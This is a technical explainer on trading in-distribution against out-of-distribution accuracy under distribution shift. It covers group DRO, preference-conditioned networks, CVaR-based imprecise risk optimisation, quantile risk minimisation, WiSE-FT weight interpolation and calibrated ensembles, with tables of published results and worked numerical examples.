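Other training environments, or rare groups within the training data, can stand in for the shifted distribution. For example, the 56 images of waterbirds on land can represent a distribution in which such images are common. Group DRO needs a group label for each training example, so someone has to suspect the spurious feature beforehand. A penalty on features whose relation to the label varies between environments can also serve as the stand-in. A method called PAIR balances this penalty against the ordinary training loss.

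A frontier traced using a stand-in for the target distribution describes the target only to the extent that the two distributions are similar. If a model's risk is 0.1 in one training group and 0.3 in another, its risk on any mixture of the two is at most 0.3. Its risk may be higher at a new hospital with a different scanner, because data from that hospital are not a mixture of the training groups. Sagawa and colleagues note that a broader set of possible distributions protects against more shifts but can produce overly pessimistic models, because training then accounts for cases that are implausible in practice.

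### When a network fits every environment

A large network may fit all its training data perfectly. Its training loss is then zero in every environment, so it dominates every model with a positive training loss anywhere, and the frontier in training loss is the single point $(0, \ldots, 0)$. Weighted sums with positive weights and worst-case objectives are all minimized at this point, so the choice between them may have little effect on the trained model.

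A model with two parameters shows why. Let environment 1 contain one training example with prediction $\theta_1$ and label 1, and environment 2 one example with prediction $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and label 3. Under squared error, $\theta = (1, 2)$ fits both examples exactly, so it minimises every weighted sum with positive weights. If we remove $\theta_2$, the model has to predict the same number for both examples. The best prediction is then $3 - 2w$, where $w$ is the weight on environment 1 and $1 - w$ is the weight on environment 2, so changing $w$ moves the model along a frontier. Penalising large parameters in the two-parameter model also makes the weights matter, because the model no longer fits both examples exactly.

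A network can reach zero training loss in every environment and still have unequal test losses, because it can memorise a few rare examples without learning anything that works on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO under standard training, a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and early stopping. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, first on training data and then on test data.

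| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, training / test | Group DRO, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 100.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% |
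| CelebA | early stopping | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 99.9% / 65.7% | 99.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 78.6% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. But it raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.9 points, even though the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. Many networks fit the same training data, and the objective can influence which one training finds, so reweighting can have an effect even when the fit is perfect.

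Regularisation alone did not help the worst group much either. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit all the training images and lost accuracy on the rarest ones first. Group DRO with the same penalty lost accuracy on other groups instead. Regularisation restored the trade-off between groups in training, and the objective determined which groups lost accuracy. The type of regularisation also matters. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

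Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on small groups can be much lower in testing than in training. For the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, it was 15.4 points lower in the smallest group and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, this adds about 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates more on the small group. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%, so neither network dominates the other on test data.

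## Training one model that can be set to any trade-off

Most of the methods above require training a separate network for each trade-off. A preference-conditioned model is a single network with a setting for the trade-off, which a user can change after training. The setting is usually a preference vector, a list of weights on the objectives. MOSEL is one such model, and most others differ from it in how the setting acts on the network.

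### One training run for a whole range

Nguyen and Le (2025), in *A Framework for Controllable Multi-objective Learning with Annealed Stein Variational Hypernetworks*, set out the usual training loop. At each step, the developer:

1. draws a random preference vector $r$, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1;
2. computes the parameters $\theta_r$ that the model uses at this setting;
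3. measures the losses on a batch of data and combines them into one number according to $r$, for example with a weighted sum;
4. updates the shared parameters $\phi$ to reduce that number.

The loop approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,s(\mathbf{L}(\theta_r),\, r)\,\big], \qquad \theta_r = h(r, \phi),$$

where $\mathbf{L}$ is the vector of losses, $s$ is the scalarisation and $h$ turns a preference vector into parameters.

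If $h$ is flexible enough to return the best parameters for every preference $r$, minimising the average gives the best model for each one. Otherwise, improving the model for one preference can make it worse for another.

For example, the model in the noisy-copy regression predicts $(1-a)x_1 + a x_2$, and the best $a$ is $1/(10-8w)$ when ID risk has weight $w$. Suppose $h$ can only set $a$ to a straight-line function of $w$. If training draws $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1, the line with the lowest average loss is $a = 0.065 + 0.261w$.

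| Weight on ID risk | Separate models, ID / OOD risk | One adjustable model, ID / OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 2.50 | 0.56 / 1.41 |

The adjustable model never reaches the ID end of the frontier, and the separate model dominates it at a weight of 0. The line $a = 0.1 + 0.4w$ would cover the whole frontier, but its average loss is higher (0.86 against 0.80) because it relies too much on $x_2$ at the middle settings. Training for a low average loss therefore does not guarantee that a model covers the frontier.

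### Three designs and their size

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. Navon and colleagues introduced the Pareto hypernetwork in 2020. In it, a small network turns the preference vector into a list of features, and further layers turn those features into every weight of the target network, which makes the predictions.

COSMOS, by Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), feeds the preference vector into an ordinary network as an extra input. It adds a penalty to the weighted sum of losses to align them with the requested preference.

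PaMaL, by Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2023), trains one full set of weights per objective and mixes them in the proportions of the preference vector. Their later method, PaLoRA, keeps one shared set of weights and mixes only small corrections, one per objective. Each correction is a low-rank adapter, the product of two thin matrices, so it takes far less storage than a full matrix.

Take a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and two objectives. The layer has a million weights, ignoring constant terms.

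| Design | Weights needed for this layer |
|---|---|
| Hypernetwork with 100 features | 100 million to generate the layer |
| Preference as extra input | 1 million, plus 2,000 for two more inputs |
| Mixing full sets of weights | 2 million |
| Mixing adapters of rank 4 | 1 million, plus 16,000 |

A user who has settled on a preference can run the hypernetwork or do the mixing just once, then keep the resulting ordinary layer of a million weights. A hypernetwork's large computing requirements therefore matter mainly during training and for users who want to keep changing the setting.

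### Measured frontiers

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Voronoi-grid-based Pareto Front Learning and Its Application to Collaborative Federated Learning*, compared several of these models by hypervolume, which measures how much of the loss space a set of models dominates. They evaluated each model at 25 preference vectors and averaged five runs. The last column shows their own method, a hypernetwork trained to increase hypervolume directly and spread out its solutions.

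| Test | Objectives | Hypernetwork, weighted sum | COSMOS | Hypernetwork, hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping digits | 2 | 2.976 | 2.977 | 3.008 |
| Two overlapping items of clothing | 2 | 2.283 | 2.274 | 2.328 |
| A digit and an item of clothing | 2 | 2.881 | 2.857 | 2.947 |
| Drug reviews | 2 | 1.174 | did not converge | 1.320 |
| Four metals (Jura) | 4 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.935 |
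| Seven joints of a robot arm (SARCOS) | 7 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.939 |

Where COSMOS converged, its results differ from the weighted-sum hypernetwork's by about one standard deviation or less, so there is little reason here to use the larger design. The third method has the highest average everywhere, but its training loss rewards the same quantity that the table measures. The comparison does not include separately trained networks, so it does not measure how much accuracy a developer loses by using one adjustable model instead.

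Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on that drawback in *MAdam*. They tested PaMaL and PaLoRA on the robot-arm data at eight settings, with three runs each. MAdam modifies Adam, the optimiser that most such methods use. Errors are multiplied by 100, and the hypervolumes use a different scale from those in the table above.

| Model | Hypervolume | Mean error over the eight settings |
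|---|---|---|
| PaMaL | 378 | 48.3 |
| PaMaL with MAdam | 395 | 38.5 |
| PaLoRA | 431 | 16.6 |
| PaLoRA with MAdam | 442 | 13.9 |

A network trained only for a fixed weighted sum had an average error of 11.0, lower than PaLoRA's at any setting (13.8 to 18.9). Part of that gap is expected, since a setting that favours one joint should raise the average error over all seven. But an adjustable model can also do better. On street scenes, PaLoRA scored 71.1 on segmentation against 70.1 for the fixed weighted sum, and its relative error in estimating depth was less than half as large.

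PaMaL's results are also unstable. At one setting its error averaged 87.9 with a standard deviation of 87.9, which suggests that at least one of the three runs went badly wrong.

MAdam addresses a problem caused by drawing a new preference at every training step. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose the gradients of two objectives for some parameter are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 100 and 1. If the weight on the first objective varies evenly between 0 and 1, the combined gradient has a mean square of about 34, so Adam divides by about 5.8. When the current preference puts all its weight on the second objective, the right divisor is 1, so Adam's update is less than a fifth of what it should be. The update is too large when all the weight is on the first objective, because the right divisor is then 10.

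Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes the models at different settings toward a similar compromise. MAdam keeps separate gradient statistics for each pair of objectives and combines them using the current preference. On the robot-arm data, it made each step 12% to 19% slower. Its memory use also grows with the square of the number of objectives, which would matter to a developer with dozens of hospitals.

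### Tasks are not distributions

All of these tests trade one task against another on the same distribution. In the digit test, for example, the two objectives are the errors on the top-left and bottom-right digits of the same images. The results show that one network can cover a range of compromises between tasks, but not that it can do the same between ID and OOD accuracy. If a network fit every training environment perfectly, changing the setting would also have little effect, as with the weights in a weighted sum.

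Chen, Wu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on federated learning, in which several participants train together without sharing their data. This setting is closer to distribution shift because the data differ between participants. Each objective is the loss on one participant's data. A hypernetwork takes a preference vector with one weight per participant, and each participant searches for the vector that works best on its own validation data. The weights each participant finds indicate whose data are useful to it.

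Replacing the hypernetwork's training method in one such system raised mean accuracy on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images from 47.1% to 58.4%. In another system, which predicts deaths in intensive care, mean AUC over ten participants rose from 0.748 to 0.798, although it fell for three of them. Although these experiments involve several distributions, each participant tests on its own kind of data, so the results give no evidence about performance at a hospital that took no part in training.

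### Leaving the choice to the operator

*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) applies an adjustable model to unseen environments. It considers the case where an engineer trains the model and a separate operator uses it. For example, an engineer may train a diagnostic model on data from European hospitals without knowing whether doctors will use it inside or outside Europe. A model trained for the average hospital won't suit a cautious doctor, and one trained for the worst case won't suit a doctor at a typical hospital. The doctor knows more about where the model will be used but usually can't retrain it.

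More data from the same hospitals would give better estimates of the risks there, but would not tell the engineer where doctors will use the model. Singh and colleagues describe this second kind of uncertainty with a credal set $\mathcal{K}$, a set of distributions that might turn out to be the deployment distribution. They don't attach probabilities to its members. Lemma 3.1 states when such a set supports a preference between two models:

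$$f \succeq g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R_P(f) \le R_P(g) \ \text{ for every } P \in \mathcal{K}.$$

An engineer can prefer $f$ to $g$ only if $f$ is no worse on every distribution in the set $\mathcal{K}$. When $\mathcal{K}$ consists of all mixtures of the training environments, the engineer only needs to check the environments themselves, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on those environments. The condition then holds if $f$ dominates $g$ or has the same risk as $g$ in every environment, and fails otherwise.

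Suppose $f$ has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in two hospitals, and $g$ has a risk of 0.3 in both. If a share $p$ of future patients resembles those of the first hospital, the risk of $f$ is $0.4 - 0.2p$, which is lower than 0.3 when $p$ is above one half. If every value of $p$ is possible, neither model has the lower risk throughout. If the engineer can rule out shares below 60%, $f$ has the lower risk for every remaining value. Without such knowledge, ranking the models requires a judgement that can't be derived from the data, and Singh and colleagues want the operator to make it.

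### Conditional value-at-risk

Singh and colleagues have the operator set a single number, the level $\lambda$ of a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). With equally weighted environments, CVaR at level $\lambda$ is the average risk over the worst $1-\lambda$ share of them. Singh and colleagues consider a separate weight for every environment hard to interpret. An operator setting such weights might, for instance, put most weight on the environments where the model already does well.

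To write this exactly, let $F(r)$ be the share of environments with a risk of at most $r$, and let $r_\lambda$ be the smallest observed risk for which $F(r_\lambda) \ge \lambda$. Then for $\lambda$ below 1,

$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda = \eta\, r_\lambda + (1-\eta)\,\big(\text{average of the risks above } r_\lambda\big), \qquad \eta = \frac{F(r_\lambda) - \lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The term with $\eta$ handles levels where the cut falls partway through an environment. If no risk is above $r_\lambda$, then $\eta = 1$ and the second term disappears.

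Take five environments with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| $\lambda$ | Environments that count | CVaR | $\lambda$-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | the worst four | 0.475 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | the worst three | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | the worst two and half of the next | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | the worst two | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | the worst one | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 1 | the worst one | 0.90 | 0.9 |

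At $\lambda = 0.5$, CVaR averages the losses of the worst two and a half of the five environments, which gives $(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3)/2.5 = 0.62$. The formula gives the same value, with $r_\lambda = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.2$. At $\lambda = 0$, CVaR is the ordinary average, as in ERM on equally sized environments. From $\lambda = 0.8$ upward, it is the highest loss, which group DRO minimises.

### Quantile risk minimisation

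The last column of the table describes a related method from *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood et al., 2022). The method treats environments as random draws from a distribution and chooses the model that minimises a quantile of the risk across them. If a model's 0.9-quantile is 0.5, its risk in a new environment is at most 0.5 with probability at least 0.9, provided that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones. The developer picks the quantile before training, so a different level of caution requires training another model.

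A quantile doesn't depend on how high the losses are in the environments beyond it. If the highest loss in the example rose from 0.9 to 5, the 0.8-quantile would remain 0.5, while CVaR at 0.8 would rise to 5. The quantile may be enough for an operator who can tolerate a rare failure of any size, but a hospital probably can't tolerate one.

An estimated quantile can also exceed every risk in the training data, which CVaR cannot. With few environments, a developer has to smooth the observed risks into a continuous distribution. If that distribution is normal, the quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows without limit as the level approaches 1. At very high levels the method therefore favours models whose risks are nearly equal across environments, even if another model has more varied risks that are lower in every environment.

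Singh and colleagues object to assuming a distribution over environments. They argue that averaging over it gives a single data distribution, which reduces the problem to ordinary learning on that distribution. This is true for the expected loss, but minimising a quantile of the risk is a different problem, because two models with the same average risk can have different quantiles. A more practical difficulty is that data from ten training hospitals provide little information about the worst 5% of hospitals.

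### The training algorithm

Singh and colleagues train a network $h(x, \lambda)$ that takes both an input and a risk level. For a small model, a hypernetwork computes the weights from $\lambda$. For a network with several layers, they insert FiLM layers, which multiply and shift each hidden feature by amounts that depend on $\lambda$. At each level the network should have a low CVaR at that same level, so a natural objective is the average

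$$J_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim Q}\big[\text{CVaR}_\lambda\big(\mathbf{R}(h(\cdot, \lambda))\big)\big],$$

where $Q$ is a distribution over levels. They prove that if some network in the class is optimal at every level, minimising $J_Q$ gives an optimal model at every level to which $Q$ assigns positive density. The choice of $Q$ would then not matter. It does matter for a limited class, as in the straight-line example, where drawing $w$ mostly near 1 would have improved the ID end at the expense of the other.

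A uniform $Q$ is the usual choice, but Singh and colleagues regard it as a judgement that all levels are equally likely, which the engineer has no grounds to make. Their algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), chooses $Q$ again at every step:

1. Draw several values of $\lambda$ from the current $Q$.
2. For each value, compute the network's risk in every training environment and combine these risks with CVaR at that level.
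3. Compute the gradient of each result, and adjust $Q$ so that the average gradient is as short as possible.
4. Draw new values of $\lambda$ from the adjusted $Q$ and take a step against their average gradient.

This extends MGDA from a few losses to a continuous range of them. When the shortest average gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the CVaR at every level. In the proof, $Q$ can be any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The experiments restrict $Q$ to the two-parameter Beta family, but the proof relies on mixtures that this family doesn't contain, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly to the algorithm as implemented.

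A second result bounds how far the trained model is from the best model at the operator's level. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{m}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per environment and $m$ is the number of levels drawn. The result assumes that the combined risk is linear in the environment risks, which is true of the average but not of CVaR at higher levels. For example, the risk vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a maximum of 1, and their sum $(1, 1)$ also has a maximum of 1, but a linear measure would give 2.

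### Experiments on unseen environments

Singh and colleagues score each model by its maximum regret. At every level $\lambda$ an operator might choose, they compare the model's CVaR with that of a model trained for that level alone, and they report the largest gap.

The synthetic task has 250 training and 250 test environments, each with 100 examples of a linear relation between one input and the label. The slope is between 1 and 1.1 in about half of the environments and between −1.1 and −1 in the rest, so no single line fits them all. The other task is to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. Each season is one environment, with the four seasons of one year used for training and those of the next for testing. This is a real shift over time, but a small test.

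| Training | Synthetic, against fixed models | Synthetic, against adjustable models | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the average case | 6.18 | – | 4.81 |
| Fixed at the worst case | 2.01 | – | 0.66 |
| Adjustable, uniform $Q$ | – | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Adjustable, IRO | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The two synthetic columns come from separate comparisons, so IRO has a different score in each. Most of the improvement over the average-case model comes from making the trade-off adjustable. Choosing $Q$ at every step reduces the regret further, from 0.94 to 0.56 in the synthetic task.

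On the rental data, IRO did better at high levels than the models trained for those levels alone. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding data from the easier environments. With four seasons, any level from 0.75 up uses only the worst one. An adjustable network varies smoothly with $\lambda$, so at high levels it can benefit from what it learned at lower ones. The comparisons between tasks don't show this advantage.

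The third experiment uses coloured digits. Shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time, and $e$ is the probability that a red digit belongs to the positive class. In seven of the ten training environments $e$ is at most 0.14, and in the other three it is 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99. VREx penalises differences in risk between environments, and EQRM is the training algorithm for quantile risk minimisation. The last column gives the largest shortfall, in percentage points, from the best possible classifier for each environment.

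| Method | $e=0$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=1$ | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% | 45.9 |
| IRM | 72.0% | 69.7% | 67.7% | 32.3 |
| EQRM | 67.8% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 32.2 |
| VREx | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% | 31.5 |
| IRO | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Best possible | 100% | 75% | 100% | – |

IRO's row mixes two settings of $\lambda$, which is why it appears to combine the strengths of ERM and the invariant methods. Singh and colleagues describe the operator as choosing $\lambda = 0$ for $e = 0$ and a level near 1 for the other two environments, whereas every other row is a fixed model. The accuracies of 95.8% at one extreme and 70.3% at the other are therefore those available to an operator who knows which kind of environment to expect, not those of a single predictor.

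A network trained with a uniform $Q$ came close, with 96.0% and 68.3% at the two extremes. Group DRO was about five points more accurate than IRO at $e = 1$, even though IRO at the highest level is also designed to minimise the worst risk. The adjustable model therefore doesn't always match a dedicated one.

### What the setting cannot do

The operator has to know how cautious to be. On the coloured digits, a wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy, because at $\lambda = 0$ the network behaves much like ERM, whose accuracy falls to 28.3% at $e = 1$. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may struggle to say how risk-averse they are, and that questioning them may produce a range of plausible levels rather than one.

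Besides caution, an operator may want to express which environments matter most. CVaR cannot capture this because it ignores which environment is which and never gives an easier one more weight than a harder one. Suppose one model has risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in two hospitals, and another has risks of 0.4 and 0.15. The first has a lower CVaR at every level, so no setting favours the second. Yet a doctor whose patients resemble those of the second hospital should choose the second model. A preference vector with one weight per hospital can express that knowledge, but the operator then has more numbers to set.

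Training also takes more computation. The extra computation is proportional to the number of levels drawn at each step, but the error of the estimated gradient shrinks only with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

The most serious limitation is that every setting uses only risks from the training environments. Singh and colleagues tested this with two training environments, $e = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, and a test environment with $e = 0.9$. A model that predicts from colour has error rates of 10% and 20% in training, and one that predicts from shape has 25% in both. The colour model has lower error on every mixture of the two training environments, so by Lemma 3.1 it is preferable at every level of caution, even though it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

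| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% |
| IRO | 28.4% |
| IRM | 69.7% |
| EQRM | 71.4% |
| VREx | 71.6% |
| IRO with a variance penalty | 71.4% |
| Network trained without colour | 73.5% |

IRO did no better than ERM until Singh and colleagues added $\lambda$ times the variance of the environment risks to its objective. The variance penalty favours shape because shape's error rate is the same in both environments. But colour's error rates are lower and their variance is only 0.0025, so at the highest level of caution shape scores better only if the multiplier exceeds 20. The multiplier in the printed formula is at most 1, so the experiment presumably scaled the penalty further. The risks in the two training environments alone give no reason to prefer shape, so the developer who sets that multiplier is assuming that a relation which varies a little between training environments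 may vary much more elsewhere.

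## Moving along the frontier after training

Developers often fine-tune a network that somebody else has pretrained on a very large dataset, using a smaller dataset for their own task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on data like the smaller dataset but can lower it on other data. ID here means the distribution of the fine-tuning data, even when describing the pretrained network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

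Some remedies for the loss move a model along the frontier, so that OOD accuracy rises and ID accuracy falls. Others push the observed frontier outward by producing a model that dominates earlier ones. (The true frontier for the network does not move, because the class already contains every setting of its weights, including settings that nobody has found.)

### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

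In an early study of this process, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. After every epoch, they measured effective robustness, the OOD accuracy above the baseline trend. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then faded. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

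In these experiments, effective robustness declined even though ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Two hypothetical checkpoints from one run show how this can happen.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Baseline OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of fine-tuning | 70% | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| End of fine-tuning | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The final checkpoint dominates the middle one, so a developer has no reason to stop early. The loss is only relative to a hypothetical network that keeps its four-point advantage at 80% ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues discussed several ways to preserve the advantage and found that none worked.

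Larger networks, larger and more diverse pretraining datasets, and harder fine-tuning examples all raised the peak. At their peak, the pretrained networks correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. When fine-tuning ended, the networks still had some effective robustness on two of the OOD test sets, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), but not on ImageNet-V2.

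### When fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy

Fine-tuning can lower the OOD accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and their captions from the web, because CLIP can already do the task without fine-tuning. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", which is known as zero-shot classification.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP network on ImageNet. They measured OOD accuracy on five test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, sketches of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Fine-tuning all the layers raised ID accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% and lowered average OOD accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%. Training only the last layer gave 85.2% and 72.6%, so none of the three networks, including the original, dominates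 another.

The learning rate also mattered. On a smaller CLIP network, raising it from $10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ increased ID accuracy by 5 points and lowered OOD accuracy by 8. In another comparison, two learning rates gave ID accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but OOD accuracy differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tuned the learning rate on ID data alone would see little difference between those two networks.

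### Weight interpolation

The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. If $\theta_0$ is the list of pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the list after fine-tuning, the new network has weights

$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

For example, if a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, $a = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4. Sweeping $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve of ID and OOD accuracies that starts at the zero-shot network and ends at the fine-tuned one. Each point requires a new evaluation but no new training, and each network takes no longer to run than the original.

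| Network | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, $a = 0.5$ | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned, $a = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The even mixture in the last row dominates every other network in the table. It is also better than the zero-shot network and both fine-tuned networks on each of the five OOD test sets separately, so this result does not depend on averaging them. (The mixture in the row above is slightly better on ImageNet-R, at 89.6% against 89.4%.)

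A developer could also compromise by picking one of the two original networks at random for each image. Picking each network half the time would give 81.4% ID and 71.0% OOD accuracy. The even mixture of weights is more than 5 points better on both.

Interpolation pushes the observed frontier outward, and the mixing proportion then moves the model along the new frontier. ID accuracy peaks at one value of $a$ and OOD accuracy at another, and only the mixtures between these two peaks involve a trade-off. In this experiment there was little left to trade. The best ID accuracy at any proportion was 87.1% and the best OOD accuracy was 77.4%, so the even mixture was within half a point of both. (These best values come from choosing $a$ on the test data.)

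On six further shifts, the even mixture raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points. These shifts included satellite images and wildlife photographs, on which the zero-shot network was less than 30% accurate. The gain was smaller for a network pretrained on JFT, a collection of 300 million labelled images. A mixing proportion of 0.8 raised its OOD accuracy by 2.2 points and kept ID accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned network's.

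Wortsman and colleagues also compared the sweep with changes to the learning rate, the number of epochs and other training settings. None of these changes matched the best part of the interpolation curve. The only other method that matched it was a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, which, like interpolation, combines several networks into one.

### Why a mixture can beat both networks

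The earlier regression with a noisy copy of the label shows how this is possible. Let one model predict $x_1$ and the other predict $x_2$, the copy that becomes noisier OOD. Interpolating their weights gives the model $(1-a)x_1 + a x_2$.

| $a$ | ID risk | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ($x_1$ alone) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 ($x_2$ alone) | 1 | 9 |

The mixture with $a = 0.1$ has lower risk than either original model on both distributions, because the two models make independent errors that partly cancel.

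When a developer fine-tunes only CLIP's last layer, averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights is the same as averaging the two networks' class scores, because that layer is linear. If the networks disagree about a picture, the average favors the class with the larger lead. For example, if the fine-tuned network scores "lemon" 4 points above "orange" and the zero-shot network scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon", the average puts "lemon" 1.5 points ahead.

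This rule works well if each network is more confident where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network had larger leads on ImageNet, and the zero-shot network had larger leads on the shifted data. When the two networks disagreed, the zero-shot network's choice prevailed more often on most of the shifted test sets. The exception was ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

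When all layers are fine-tuned, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores and has no general reason to work. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives accuracy no better than chance. But if two networks start from the same pretrained weights, the straight line between their weights often stays in a region of low error. One conjecture is that points on this line are closer to the middle of that region than either end is. Wortsman and colleagues see a similar pattern between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, but they leave open the shape of the region and the link between ID and OOD error.

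Other fine-tuning methods may move the weights out of this region. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* raises this possibility for its own 2023 method, which trains on partly masked images. The paper also tests an alternative that uses the interpolated network as a teacher during fine-tuning. The final network learns to match the teacher's predictions and does not need to have the same weights.

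### Calibrated ensembles

Averaging predictions avoids the need for a low-error path between two sets of weights. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combine a standard model from ordinary training with a robust model, such as one trained to ignore spurious features. The standard model is usually more accurate ID and the robust model more accurate OOD. The method has three steps:

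1. Divide each model's class scores by a constant, its temperature, so that its average confidence on held-out ID data matches its accuracy there.
2. For each new input, turn the scores into probabilities and average the two models' probabilities.
3. Predict the label with the highest average.

Neither the temperatures nor the average require any OOD data.

The first step, calibration, matters because neural networks are often overconfident, to different degrees. Suppose the standard model gives label A a probability of 99% but is right only 70% of the time when it is this confident. The robust model gives the other label, B, a calibrated probability of 80%. Without calibration, A's average probability is 59.5%, so the combined prediction is A. If calibration lowers the standard model's 99% to 70%, A's average falls to 45% and the prediction becomes B.

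Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven natural shifts, including changes of region, image style and subpopulation. The averages over the eleven datasets are:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

On average, the ensemble pushes the frontier outward, but a developer has to run two models for every prediction. Calibrating the models and weighting them equally worked better than tuning the ensemble's weights on ID validation data.

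The theory behind the method assumes that the two models' outputs are independent given the label and that the classes are equally common. If both models are also calibrated on ID data, the best way to combine them on that data is to multiply their probabilities. Under a shift, ID calibration doesn't guarantee that multiplying is best, and the result depends on what happens to the spurious features. The practical method averages the probabilities instead, because Kumar and colleagues found this somewhat more reliable OOD.

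In the shape-and-colour example, suppose the standard model follows colour with 90% confidence and the robust model follows shape with 75% confidence. When they disagree on ID data, the label indicated by colour gets an average probability of 57.5%, so the ensemble follows colour and its ID accuracy is 90%.

If the OOD images are grey, the standard model has no colour cue and gives each label a probability of 50%. The ensemble's prediction then depends only on the shape model, so it is right 75% of the time. The ensemble therefore dominates the shape model, with the same 75% OOD accuracy and a higher ID accuracy of 90% rather than 75%.

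If the correlation between colour and label instead reverses OOD, the standard model remains confident but is usually wrong. The ensemble still follows the standard model, so it is right only 10% of the time. As the earlier calculation showed, no rule with 90% ID accuracy does better.

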